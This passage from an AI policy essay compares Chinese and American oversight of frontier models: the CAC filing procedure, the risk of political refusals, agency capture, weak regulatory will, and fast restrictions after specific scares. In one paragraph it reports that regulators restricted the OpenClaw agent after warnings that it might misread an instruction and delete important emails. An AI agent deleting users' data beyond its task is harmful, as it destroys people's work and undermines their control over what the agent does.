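Adding frontier safety tests to the CAC's filing procedure could do harm even if the tests worked. The CAC built the procedure largely to control political speech, and tests for pathogen and hacking risks would give the same officials another reason to refuse a model. Outsiders might not be able to tell a safety refusal from a political one. Chinese regulators could reduce the problem by giving the frontier tests to a separate technical body that published its results. Foreign governments would want the results published anyway, since they could learn nothing about frontier risk from an unexplained refusal.

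Industrial policy is a danger in both countries, and it already shows in China's draft export rules. In the American case, the complaint about Fable came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic that year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but a company in Anthropic's position couldn't rule it out. Some critics fear that industry would capture a new agency. Rasser replies that the June order already depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public findings and court review would improve on that, but they would not help in China, where courts seldom overrule a central ministry on national security.

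Agencies may also lack the will to use their powers, and this objection is harder to answer. TC260 could have added tests for frontier risks to the filing standard in 2025 but did not. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

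Both governments have nevertheless acted fast after a specific scare. Commerce did so with Fable. Zhang and colleagues report that in March 2026 Chinese regulators quickly restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government offices. The regulators were worried about data security, and the national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete important emails. Each government restricted who could use a finished product, which is easier than limiting what its own developers may build.

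Singer expects that Beijing's opposition to slowing down could soften as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The current filing tests don't cover such risk. The CAC could add tests for it with little effort, and Chinese leaders could then judge the risk by their own country's results instead of an American company's warnings.
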